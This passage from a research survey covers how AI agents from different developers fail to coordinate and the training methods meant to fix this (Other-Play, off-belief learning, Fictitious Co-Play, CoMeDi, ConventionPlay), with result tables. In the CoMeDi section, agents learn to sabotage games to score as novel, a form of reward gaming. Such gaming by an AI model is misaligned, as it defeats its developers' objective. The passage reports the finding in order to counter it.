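Premise 5 is that protocols, prompts and talk don't fix enough of the mismatches. Protocols already settle some choices. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives software a standard way to list tools and call them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents describe their skills, exchange messages and report progress on a task.

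Two purchasing agents that use A2A can read each other's messages, but the protocol doesn't specify which agent makes the first offer or whether an unanswered offer lapses. If both wait for the other to start, they comply fully with the protocol and nothing happens. An industry can add rules for such cases once someone notices them. It is harder to add a rule for a default that nobody thinks of as a choice, like the order of row and column that confused two copies of Grok 3 in the maze experiment.

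The agent also has to follow a written rule, and some fine-tuned models in the tool experiments kept using the old names. Prompts warning against arbitrary codes worked in Cat & Dog, but both developers have to use them. Hayler and colleagues also found that such prompts can make agents too cautious, so that they keep choosing the safe option in games where they could have formed a convention as they played.

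### Adjusting to feedback

Agents that start with different conventions can still succeed if they adjust quickly. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) tested this with a number game in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was.

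Groups of language models played with the same targets and group sizes as people had in an earlier experiment. The table gives the average number of rounds the groups needed, counting unsolved games as 15, the maximum. Small groups had two or three players and large ones had 10 to 17. The three models named here wrote out their reasoning before answering. All the models in the study are well behind today's best.

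| Players | Small, exact error | Small, direction only | Large, exact error | Large, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.34 | 9.29 | 11.05 | 12.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.02 | 6.65 | 12.00 | 12.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.98 | 8.09 | 15.00 | 14.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.34 | 7.21 | 14.75 | 14.10 |
| Mixed models | 13.82 | 8.42 | 15.00 | 14.05 |

People did better when they knew the exact error, but many of the models did worse. In small groups that knew only the direction of the error, every model in the table was faster than people.

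Players can keep missing a target despite exact feedback if they all respond to it in the same way. If two players are together 20 short and each adds 20, they end up 20 over. If each then subtracts 20, they are 20 short again. With three players, the same rule doubles the error every round. The group would succeed at once if one player made the whole correction and the others repeated their last number, but that requires players to respond differently to the same feedback.

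If a group changes its total by $g$ times the error, the new error is $(1-g)$ times the old one. The average $g$ was about 0.77 for people and 1.39 for models. People typically left 23% of the error uncorrected, while the models overshot by 39% of the error.

About 4% of people in small groups and 19% in large ones kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. None of the models did this. In a separate test with small groups, telling the models to develop consistent roles didn't reliably help.

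The mixed groups are the most relevant to the argument about variety. With exact feedback, small mixed groups averaged 13.82 rounds, compared with 11.33 for the slowest small group made up of one model. When the feedback gave only a direction, mixed groups did about as well as the others. So different models sometimes adjusted worse together, although their shared tendency to overcorrect explains part of their difficulty.

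Maini and colleagues changed this tendency by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B to repeat its last number. The model almost never did this at first and almost always did by the end of training. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games, because some players have to adjust while others hold still. A company can't find the right balance by testing its agent alone, because the balance depends on how much the other players adjust.

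### Talking during the task

Talking helps agents divide up their work, but they can still end up doing the work worse. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) uses PARTNR, a set of household tasks for simulated robots. Two agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, start in different rooms of a house and see only what they have explored. Only the humanoid can do things like clean or fill objects.

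The study compared silent agents with agents that could send messages. Sending a message used up a turn in some versions but not in others. A clash meant that both agents chose the same action on the same object at the same time. The table shows results, in percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

| Messages | Clashes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 70.6 |
| Cost a turn | 1.5 | 52.9 |
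| Cost a turn, prompt encourages them | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| Free | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| Free, prompt encourages them | 1.4 | 39.2 |

Dialogue nearly eliminated clashes, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Two other models showed the same pattern, with completion falling by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. The study reports that these comparisons covered 80 tasks, but the percentages for Sonnet match whole numbers of tasks out of 51, not 80, so the sample may have been smaller.

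The silent agents completed most of their tasks despite clashing almost constantly, so a clash must usually have done little harm. The messages caused a more serious problem. About two thirds of the objects mentioned in them were ones that neither agent had seen. Agents made plans around these objects or assured each other that a task was done. In one case, both came to believe they had finished a task when they had completed none of it.

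Dialogue helped when it conveyed real information. In one task, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to a shelf. They completed a third of the task when silent and all of it when they could talk. This fits the maze experiment, where a clear opening message from o3 helped weaker models.

These failures would occur even if both agents had identical conventions, so they don't show that fine-tunes are incompatible. But they weaken the assumption that agents can always resolve a mismatch by talking.

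### Conventions that form over repeated meetings

Agents that meet often can develop a convention without anyone designing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) using the naming game, in which two agents from a population each choose a name and try to match. Agents use their memory of past rounds to guess what their next partner will choose. With language models as the agents, this was enough to produce conventions shared by the whole population.

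Some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. A population can therefore favor a convention that testing agents individually would not reveal. Small groups that never changed their choice could also overturn an established convention. In experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the population, although real-world estimates range from 0.3% to 40%.

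Critics objected that the models might only be repeating their training data, and that it is trivial for a model to keep choosing a name that has worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that these objections overlook the collective bias and the tipping points. For coordination, where the behavior comes from matters less than whether it also occurs in unfamiliar situations, where the training data doesn't help.

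A fine-tune that can't change its convention would act like one of these stubborn groups. If it makes up 25% of the agents and everyone else follows another convention, random pairs match 62.5% of the time. If all the others switch to its convention, every pair matches. An inflexible fine-tune can therefore restore agreement, but if several companies have inflexible fine-tunes with different conventions, the remaining agents can't match them all.

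This kind of repair also takes time and memory. An agent that starts each job with no record of earlier ones has to learn the convention again, and it gains nothing from a partner it meets only once.

### When agents are too similar

Reducing variety has its own risks. Suppose three models check a document and each misses a particular error 10% of the time. At least two of them will miss it 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the extra checkers add nothing. Since models from different developers already give similar answers to many questions, a company that wants an independent check may prefer a model with a different training history.

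Similar agents also get in each other's way when they have to make different choices. Suppose a share $d$ of meetings requires this and the rest require a match. If agents with the same convention always choose alike and agents with different conventions always choose differently, the share of meetings that fail is

$$F = (1-d)(1-M) + dM.$$

If 20% of meetings require different choices ($d = 0.2$), a population with a single convention fails in 20% of meetings, one with a 90/10 split fails in 31%, and one with two equal groups fails in 50%. More variety lowers the failure rate only if more than half of meetings require different choices, although a few serious deadlocks could still do more harm than many minor mismatches.

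Agents can avoid this trade-off with a rule based on a difference in their situations, such as giving priority to the car going uphill, as long as every company adopts the same rule.

### Standoffs between robotaxis

A well-known example of excessive similarity is the encounter between two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, shown in a video that the Oxford researcher Jakob Foerster posted in July 2024. A simple model shows why such encounters can take so long. Suppose each car independently moves forward with probability $q$ at each attempt, and they succeed only if exactly one moves. The chance of success is $2q(1-q)$. If both cars usually yield, with $q = 0.05$, they succeed 9.5% of the time and need more than ten attempts on average. If one car instead has $q = 0.95$, the pair succeeds about 90% of the time.

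DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a TikTok clip of a similar scene, in which two cars repeatedly try to edge past each other. Miami New Times describes another, in which two Waymos sit motionless at a Miami Beach intersection while traffic builds up. Video can't show which rules the cars were following, so the cars' similarity is a plausible but not established explanation.

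In another case in San Francisco, two Waymos made "minor contact at low speed" while turning on a dead-end street, according to the company, quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. A third Waymo then couldn't get through.

Cars from different companies have also blocked each other. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, as Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. The incident isn't a clear case of clashing conventions, because it began with a wrong turn.

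None of these reports attributes a standoff to mismatched fine-tunes. The clearest example of such a failure is still the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues.

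## Training rules that avoid arbitrary conventions

Self-play agents coordinate poorly with strangers because they learn conventions that could just as easily have turned out differently in another training run. One group of methods trains agents never to depend on such conventions.

### Why a stranger should pull the odd lever

In the ten-lever game from Hu and colleagues, players get a reward if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth, and strangers can tell the levers apart only by their rewards.

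Suppose a player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$. Nothing distinguishes the other nine, so the player pulls each of them with probability $(1-p)/9$. If both players follow this rule, they average

$$0.9p^2 + 9\left(\frac{1-p}{9}\right)^2 = 0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This curve is U-shaped, so the best value of $p$ is at one end. The players average 0.11 at $p=0$ and 0.9 at $p=1$. The odd lever would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.12. If all ten levers paid 1, two strangers could average only 0.1, so lowering one lever's payoff lets them earn nine times as much.

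The odd lever can be the better choice even when the partner probably won't pull it. If the partner pulls it with probability $q$, pulling it earns an average of $0.9q$, while pulling any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$. The odd lever is better once $q$ exceeds about 11%. But a partner who chooses at random pulls it only 10% of the time, so an agent that learns to play with a random partner will pull one of the other nine. Hu and colleagues tried methods that start from a random player and train each new agent to play with a simpler one. None produced high cross-play scores in Hanabi, and they note that these methods would fail in the lever game too.

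### Other-Play

A symmetry of a game is a way of relabeling its situations, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the expected score when the two players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Other-Play instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)\right],$$

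where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabeling. If the agents learn to pull the third lever, relabeling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, and they average 0.11. No relabeling moves the 0.9 lever, so agents that pull it always match.

In practice, each player sees its own random relabeling of the game in every training episode. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors. When one agent hints blue, its partner may see a hint about red, so a code that gives blue a special meaning doesn't help them score. The ranks keep their labels because players must build each stack in rank order.

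Adding Other-Play to the self-play method SAD raised its cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25. For the version of SAD that also predicts which cards are playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores barely changed. In the test with board game players, the Other-Play bot did better than the self-play bot on 15 of 20 decks and worse on 3.

Other-Play can still produce arbitrary codes if they don't depend on a particular color. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any color to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colors can't disrupt that code, but a partner from another training run may not understand it.

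### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tackled these remaining codes by changing what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. In training, the agent treats those actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but it assumes that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If an agent has seen the partial history $h$, the value of its position is

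$$\sum_{f} \Pr(f\mid h,\pi_0)\; V_{\pi_1}(f).$$

Here $f$ is a full history, including what only the partner saw, and $\Pr(f\mid h,\pi_0)$ is its probability if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far. $V_{\pi_1}(f)$ is the expected score from that point if everyone follows $\pi_1$. When $\pi_0$ acts at random, the partner's choice of action carries no hidden message. Because the rules guarantee that hints are true, a hint that a card is green still shows that it is green, but it doesn't also mean "play this card".

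In Cat & Dog, suppose Bob sees that the light is on. If Alice acts at random, she turns it on equally often for cats and dogs, so guessing earns 0 on average and Bob does better by taking 0.5. If Alice has removed the wall, he can see the animal and guess correctly for 10 points. Given Bob's responses, signaling with the light earns 0.5, ending the game earns 1, and removing the wall earns $10 - 5 = 5$, so Alice removes the wall.

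The method depends on treating the past and the future differently. If Alice also expected Bob to act at random after her move, spending points to remove the wall would be a waste, and she would end the game for 1 point. Agents trained with one of the simpler methods did that.

Hu and colleagues prove that only one policy satisfies the rule for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate training runs should reach the same policy. Developers can then repeat the process, replacing $\pi_0$ with the resulting policy. At level 2, an agent assumes that its partner played sensibly at level 1, so if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Agents therefore use conventions again, but these conventions come from the previous level's policy rather than from chance.

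The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column pairs the agents with a bot trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

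The level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points without any conventions, so conventions add only about 3 points in this game. Off-belief learning also did much better than Other-Play when paired with the human-like bot, even though that bot had learned its habits from people.

Off-belief learning works less well when players move at the same time. If two players each pick A or B and score for matching, there are no past actions to interpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Developers can treat one move as coming first, but the order may change the result, and they would have to agree on it.

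Off-belief learning also discards conventions that players form during a game. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a game with three identical levers and two rounds. Other-Play agents choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat that lever. If they don't, both switch to the lever neither pulled, so they always match in the second round and average 4/3 points. Off-belief agents assume the first choice came from a random player and keep choosing at random, which earns only 2/3.

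### Ties and unknown symmetries

With two levers instead of three, Other-Play can fail too. Players who match in the first round will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Relabeling the levers can't turn one plan into the other, so one agent may learn to repeat and another to switch.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that this is a general weakness. Other-Play doesn't consistently choose between policies that are equally good under its objective but incompatible. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the resulting method is optimal when developers share a learning algorithm but no labels. However, a tie-breaking rule is an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid, so they concluded that their formal version of the problem didn't capture the problem's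 purpose.

Other-Play also requires someone to list the symmetries, which is easy for the colors in Hanabi but hard in most realistic tasks. *Expected Return Symmetries* proposes learning them instead. In Hanabi, each developer first trains several self-play agents, then swaps pairs of actions and searches for a matching change in observations that lets the agents keep scoring well. The developer uses the 11 best relabelings for Other-Play. These relabelings can exchange equally good strategies that aren't symmetric under the game's rules, so they exclude a larger number of arbitrary codes than rearranging colors does.

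With PPO as the underlying training method, these learned relabelings gave a cross-play score of 21.64, compared with 8.61 for the 120 color symmetries and 4.02 for plain self-play. The color symmetries had worked much better with SAD and card prediction, so how well Other-Play works depends heavily on the training method it is added to.

In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game, the learned relabelings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mostly because the agents became much worse at the task. The method also can't solve the two-lever game, because it too is limited to relabelings.

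### Keeping choices random during training

Forkel and colleagues avoid the need to know any symmetries by giving agents a larger entropy bonus, which rewards them for keeping their choices random. The simple game with two levers that each pay 1 for a match shows why this can work. If the partner pulls lever 1 with probability $p$, lever 1 has an advantage of $2p-1$. With an entropy bonus of size $\alpha$, training stops changing the players' choices only when

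$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2p-1}{\alpha},$$

assuming both players use the same $p$. An even split, $p=0.5$, always satisfies this. Near that point, the left side rises with slope 4 and the right side with slope $2/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the right side is steeper and two more solutions appear, one favoring each lever. With $\alpha=0.25$, for example, the players end up pulling one of the levers about 98% of the time, and chance decides which. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, only the even split remains, so training can't turn a lucky start into a convention.

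Forkel and colleagues prove more generally that, with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes that the agent stores separate probabilities for every situation and that training follows the exact gradient. An earlier version of the paper also covered the noisy updates that real training uses, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture.

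The method nevertheless worked well in experiments with neural networks and noisy updates. In two-player Hanabi, its cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30, set by a variant of off-belief learning. Developers wouldn't need to use exactly the same bonus, because agents trained with different bonuses were almost perfectly compatible if both bonuses were high and fairly close to each other.

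A large bonus can also prevent agents from finding the best safe choice. In the ten-lever game, if a partner pulls every lever equally often, the 0.9 lever is worth 0.09 and each of the others is worth 0.1. A bonus strong enough to keep both players close to random therefore makes the 0.9 lever the least attractive, even though strangers should choose it.

Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of Cat & Dog where removing the wall deducts 8 points. Removing it is still the best policy for strangers, because it nets 2 points if Bob then guesses correctly. But during training Bob sometimes guesses wrong even when he can see the animal, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point instead.

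### Partners trained by other methods

Most of these scores come from pairing agents that share a training method. Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule developers should agree on, so such pairings are a fair test of their proposal. Agreeing once on a general rule is also easier than agreeing on every road situation or signal. But a company would still have to deal with partners whose developers never adopted the rule.

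*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) tested this with 128 Hanabi agents trained with nine methods. The last column of the table shows scores with agents from three methods that weren't designed for playing with strangers.

| Method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
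| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with card prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Adding Other-Play to SAD with card prediction improved cross-play between agents trained by that method, but not with agents trained by other methods. Adding it to plain SAD raised the score with other methods' agents from 7.3 to 12.2, still below the 13.1 that SAD with card prediction scored without Other-Play. Off-belief agents scored highest with each other and lowest with agents from other methods. Their shared policy is unique, but other training methods do not steer agents toward it.

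The choice of partners probably made off-belief learning look worse than it is. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used SAD, which the off-belief agents did not use. Off-belief agents also scored about twice as high as Other-Play agents when paired with the human-like bot, so their low score with unfamiliar self-play agents doesn't mean they would score equally low with people.

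Good cross-play scores don't guarantee that people will like an agent either. Lucas and Allen cite an experiment in which human Hanabi players reacted badly to an agent with excellent cross-play scores and strongly preferred one that its developers hadn't optimized for cross-play.

Any-Play, their own method, trains one agent to play in several different styles and a second agent to work with all of them. At the start of each game, the first agent receives a random number $z$ that sets its style. Both agents then receive

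$$R = R_{\text{game}} + \lambda\log q(z\mid o),$$

where $q(z\mid o)$ is the probability that the second agent assigns to the correct style after observing $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this extra reward. The first agent learns to make its styles easy to tell apart, and the second learns to recognize and adapt to them. Only the second agent plays with strangers.

Any-Play gave the best scores with agents trained by other methods, but it lowered the self-play score by 1.6 points. A score of 7.4 out of 25 with those agents is still poor, so Any-Play reduced the problem without solving it. It can also be sensitive to the number of styles. In Cat & Dog, separately trained agents all made the safe choice with four styles, but some pairs still clashed with two, three, five or six.

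### A shared rule in the prompt

Hayler and colleagues adapted the idea of a shared rule for use with existing language models. All the developers add the same short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, to their prompts. Under the handwritten version, a model should avoid actions that rely on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on roles that two identical players could swap.

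They also used GPT-5.4 to search for a better definition by repeatedly proposing new versions. For each version, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs, a separate step checked and revised them to follow the definition, and the search then measured how well pairs of programs coordinated in two games. The winning definition is about two thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It recommends actions that make sense under several plausible ways the partner might interpret them, and warns against actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

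With the handwritten definition, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often as a text agent in 6 of 9 games, and GPT-5.2 did so in 5 of 9. These tests paired each model with a copy of itself, so they don't show how well it would do with strangers. Average scores are also less favorable to the definition, as four of Grok's results show.

| Game | Failures without | Failures with | Score without | Score with |
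|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% | 0% | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 7.38 | 8.22 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 0% | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | −149.69 | −15.86 |

Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats a game like Cat & Dog for ten rounds, so players can work out a code early and use it for the rest of the game. With the definition, Grok chose the safe option every time, which earns exactly 50 points. A game counts as a failure only at 49.5 points or less, so Grok's failure rate fell even though its score dropped by almost half. GPT-5.2's score also fell, from 82.71 to 50, and its average score rose in only three of the nine games.

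Avoiding arbitrary choices doesn't help when every solution requires one. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long. One has to go first, but the definition discourages choosing roles that the agents could swap. Grok's agents stopped incurring the 1,000-point penalty for collapsing the bridge, but they got stuck waiting for each other more often.

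The best evidence with different models comes from the game Cat & Dog, in which Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination for five games per pairing. With the handwritten definition, every game scored 5. Without it, the pairings' average scores ranged from −1 to 7. When the researchers instead gave the models examples of good coordination in three other games, the range did not change, so stating the principle worked much better than leaving the models to infer it. But the definition suits Cat & Dog unusually well because it includes a direct warning against arbitrary signals. In the small version of Hanabi, neither definition improved text agents' scores.

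The handwritten definition had less effect on models that wrote complete programs. In Cat & Dog, the average score for programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. The only other game where it reduced the SP-XP gap was the one in which players choose between a higher payoff and a lever marked with a red arrow. Hayler and colleagues found that the programs often changed in response to the definition but rarely handled unusual situations correctly.

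The definition can even remove a convention that works. In the game where most programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, programs by different models averaged 9.53 points without the definition and 7.10 with it, which is less than the 8 points the safe option would have earned. The alphabetical code was arbitrary in that the opposite code would have worked just as well, but the models already shared it.

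The learned definition improved Grok's scores as a text agent more than the handwritten one did. It brought only modest gains for programs written by different models.

### From prompts to fine-tuning

Hayler and colleagues used their definitions only in prompts and when checking programs. For future work, they suggest rewarding models in training for following a definition, or adapting Other-Play and off-belief learning to the reinforcement learning methods used for language models. None of the other studies described here fine-tuned a language model with one of these rules either.

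A version of Other-Play could be fairly simple for choices from a list. During fine-tuning, each copy of the model would see the same options in a different random order. Always choosing the first option would then stop working, so the model would have to look for an option that stands out in any order.

Relabeling words is riskier. If training also shuffled the names of the options, the model couldn't learn to choose Saturday night or go by alphabetical order, even when its partner would make the same choice. Developers would therefore have to decide which labels to shuffle, and two companies could decide differently.

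## Training on varied partners, tasks and interfaces

Rules such as Other-Play keep agents from learning arbitrary conventions, but they help most when other developers adopt the same rule. A developer acting alone can instead train an agent with partners that follow many conventions, so it learns to recognize and follow whichever one a new partner uses.

A repeated lever game shows how much training with varied partners can help. Two players choose between two levers for ten rounds and score 1 each time they match. Half of the possible partners always pull lever 1, and the rest always pull lever 2. A self-play agent that has settled on lever 1 scores 10 with the first group and 0 with the second, an average of 5. An agent that has practiced with both groups can guess in the first round and then copy its partner's last choice, which averages 9.5. If the game lasts only one round, both agents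 average 0.5. Varied practice therefore helps only if the agent can see what its partner does and still has time to respond.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested this idea in Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 self-play agents with different random seeds, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. Then they trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

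The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners that the agent hadn't trained with. The human stand-in is a model that imitates recorded human play.

| Training partners | Human stand-in | New self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions of each agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final versions only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

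Leaving out earlier versions of the training partners cut the score with the human stand-in by more than half, even though the partners still came from 32 separate runs. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with less skilled partners, rather than from seeing the conventions of many fully trained ones.

When 114 people played with the agents, Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred them to every other type in the main comparison, including one trained with a model of human play. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agents used both almost equally, as people did, while the others strongly favored one.

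A group of 32 agents can still miss a convention. If 5% of training runs lead to a particular convention, the chance that none of the 32 runs does is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%. If only 1% do, the chance is about 72%. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large group.

### Looking for conventions that clash

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, search directly for conventions missing from their collection of agents. Their method, CoMeDi, trains agents one after another and rewards each new agent for doing well with a copy of itself but badly with the earlier agents. If the new agent did well with an earlier one, its convention would add little to the collection.

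But an agent can also do badly with others by sabotaging the game. For example, it might start by putting a plate in an odd place, where a copy of itself would know to pick it up. If the plate stays there, the agent can tell that its partner isn't a copy, and it can stop working. It then appears to have a new convention, even though it may cook the same way as the others.

To prevent this, the researchers added games that begin with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves and then continue as ordinary self-play. The agent doesn't know when the switch happens, so it loses points if it sabotages the game after seeing an untouched plate. Training maximizes

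$$J(\pi,\pi) - \alpha J(\pi,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi$ is the new agent, $\pi^*$ is the earlier agent that works best with it, and $J_M$ is the score in the mixed games. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two terms.

In a simple game where players lose by stepping off a line, agents trained without the mixed games stepped off in 16% of games with an earlier agent. When the mixed games were given a weight of $\beta = 0.5$, they never stepped off. With $\beta = 1$, the new agent moved exactly like the earlier one in 24% of games, so too much weight reduces variety.

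The researchers then trained one agent on the resulting collection and had 25 people play with it in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen. It averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 2.48 for an agent trained without the mixed games. People averaged 3.25 when playing with an expert human partner.

When playing with the CoMeDi agent, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that self-play had found, so an unusual convention probably wasn't the self-play agent's main problem. However, nobody followed a single convention all the time, and CoMeDi had prepared its agent for more of these departures.

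### Partners that also adapt

Copying a partner works only if the partner keeps making the same choice. When two copying agents play the ten-round lever game, they score 10 if they match in the first round. If they don't, each switches to the other's last lever in every round, and they score 0. They average 5, the same as a self-play agent with strangers.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent with some partners that follow one fixed convention and others that can adapt to several, but not all. To find the conventions, the researchers train self-play agents and group those with similar cross-play scores. The final agent isn't told what a new partner can do, so it learns to try a valuable convention first and adapt if the partner doesn't follow. The researchers compare this to two people trying a few languages to find the one they can best use together.

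In a 20-round matching game where all conventions had the same reward, a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 95.2 out of 100 with fixed partners but only 65.9 with adaptive ones. ConventionPlay scored 94.4 and 85.5, respectively. The next table gives results for three games in which some conventions had higher rewards than others. Even a good agent can score low in these games, because its partner may be limited to low-reward conventions.

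| Game | Partners | Fictitious Co-Play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching actions | Adaptive | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Dividing factory work | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Dividing factory work | Adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the factory game, many pairs of adaptive agents got stuck because each waited for the other to commit to a plan.

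Trying other conventions wastes time if the partner can't adapt. With a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, most other agents adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues estimate the loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5%. In two other versions of the factory game, though, ConventionPlay scored about 7 points below the best competing method. All the partners in these tests were simulated, so it isn't clear how people would react to an agent that keeps suggesting another plan.

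### When agents keep track of their partners

An agent that chooses between leading and following needs information about its partner. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied when agents learn to keep this information without being rewarded for it. The agent's partners in Overcooked differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did.

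After training, a simple classifier could predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, the agent moved the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered.

Training with varied partners wasn't enough to produce this result. Agents that trained with the same partners but couldn't assign them jobs stored less information about them than agents trained with only one partner. Training does little to reward an agent for storing information about a partner's strengths if the agent can't use it.

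The researchers also tested agents that couldn't see their partners. The partners differed in how often they made random moves. The agents averaged 9.43 soups per game after training with varied partners and 5.8 after training with only one. They could presumably learn about a partner from how the work progressed.

These partners differed in skill rather than convention. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning examples should include tasks where the right action depends on what the partner has done. If the model can succeed while ignoring its partner, adding partners may teach it little.

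### One partner in many kitchens

Varying the task can make an agent more flexible even if it always trains with a copy of itself. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) first tested this in the Dual Destination game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid that has two green squares, each equally far from both agents. They earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. Agents trained on one fixed layout may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, which can fail with a partner from another training run.

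The researchers trained other agents with random starting points and goals. On the fixed layout, which they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, where an agent that responded perfectly would score 0.955. These agents also beat self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained on that layout. Varied layouts probably push agents toward rules that depend on the goals and the partner's movements, because a rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the goals are to the left and right.

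For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. They trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps. Agents trained on generated kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens than agents trained in those five.

Fictitious Co-Play scored 0 in 100 other new kitchens, and so did E3T, a leading method for training in a single kitchen. These scores are weak evidence about their conventions, since agents trained in only one kitchen may not know how to cook in another.

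Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of a generally trained agent, each in one kitchen. The copies got better at working with new partners in that kitchen but did worse in new kitchens, though some of that loss may have come from weaker cooking skills. A company that specializes a general model could similarly improve its coordination inside the deployment and weaken it elsewhere.

Eighty people also played with the agents. E3T earned the highest scores, but people rated the agents trained on many kitchens as more adaptive, more consistent and less frustrating. People also collided with these agents less often, which may help explain the better ratings even though the teams cooked less soup.

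### Staying near a shared prior

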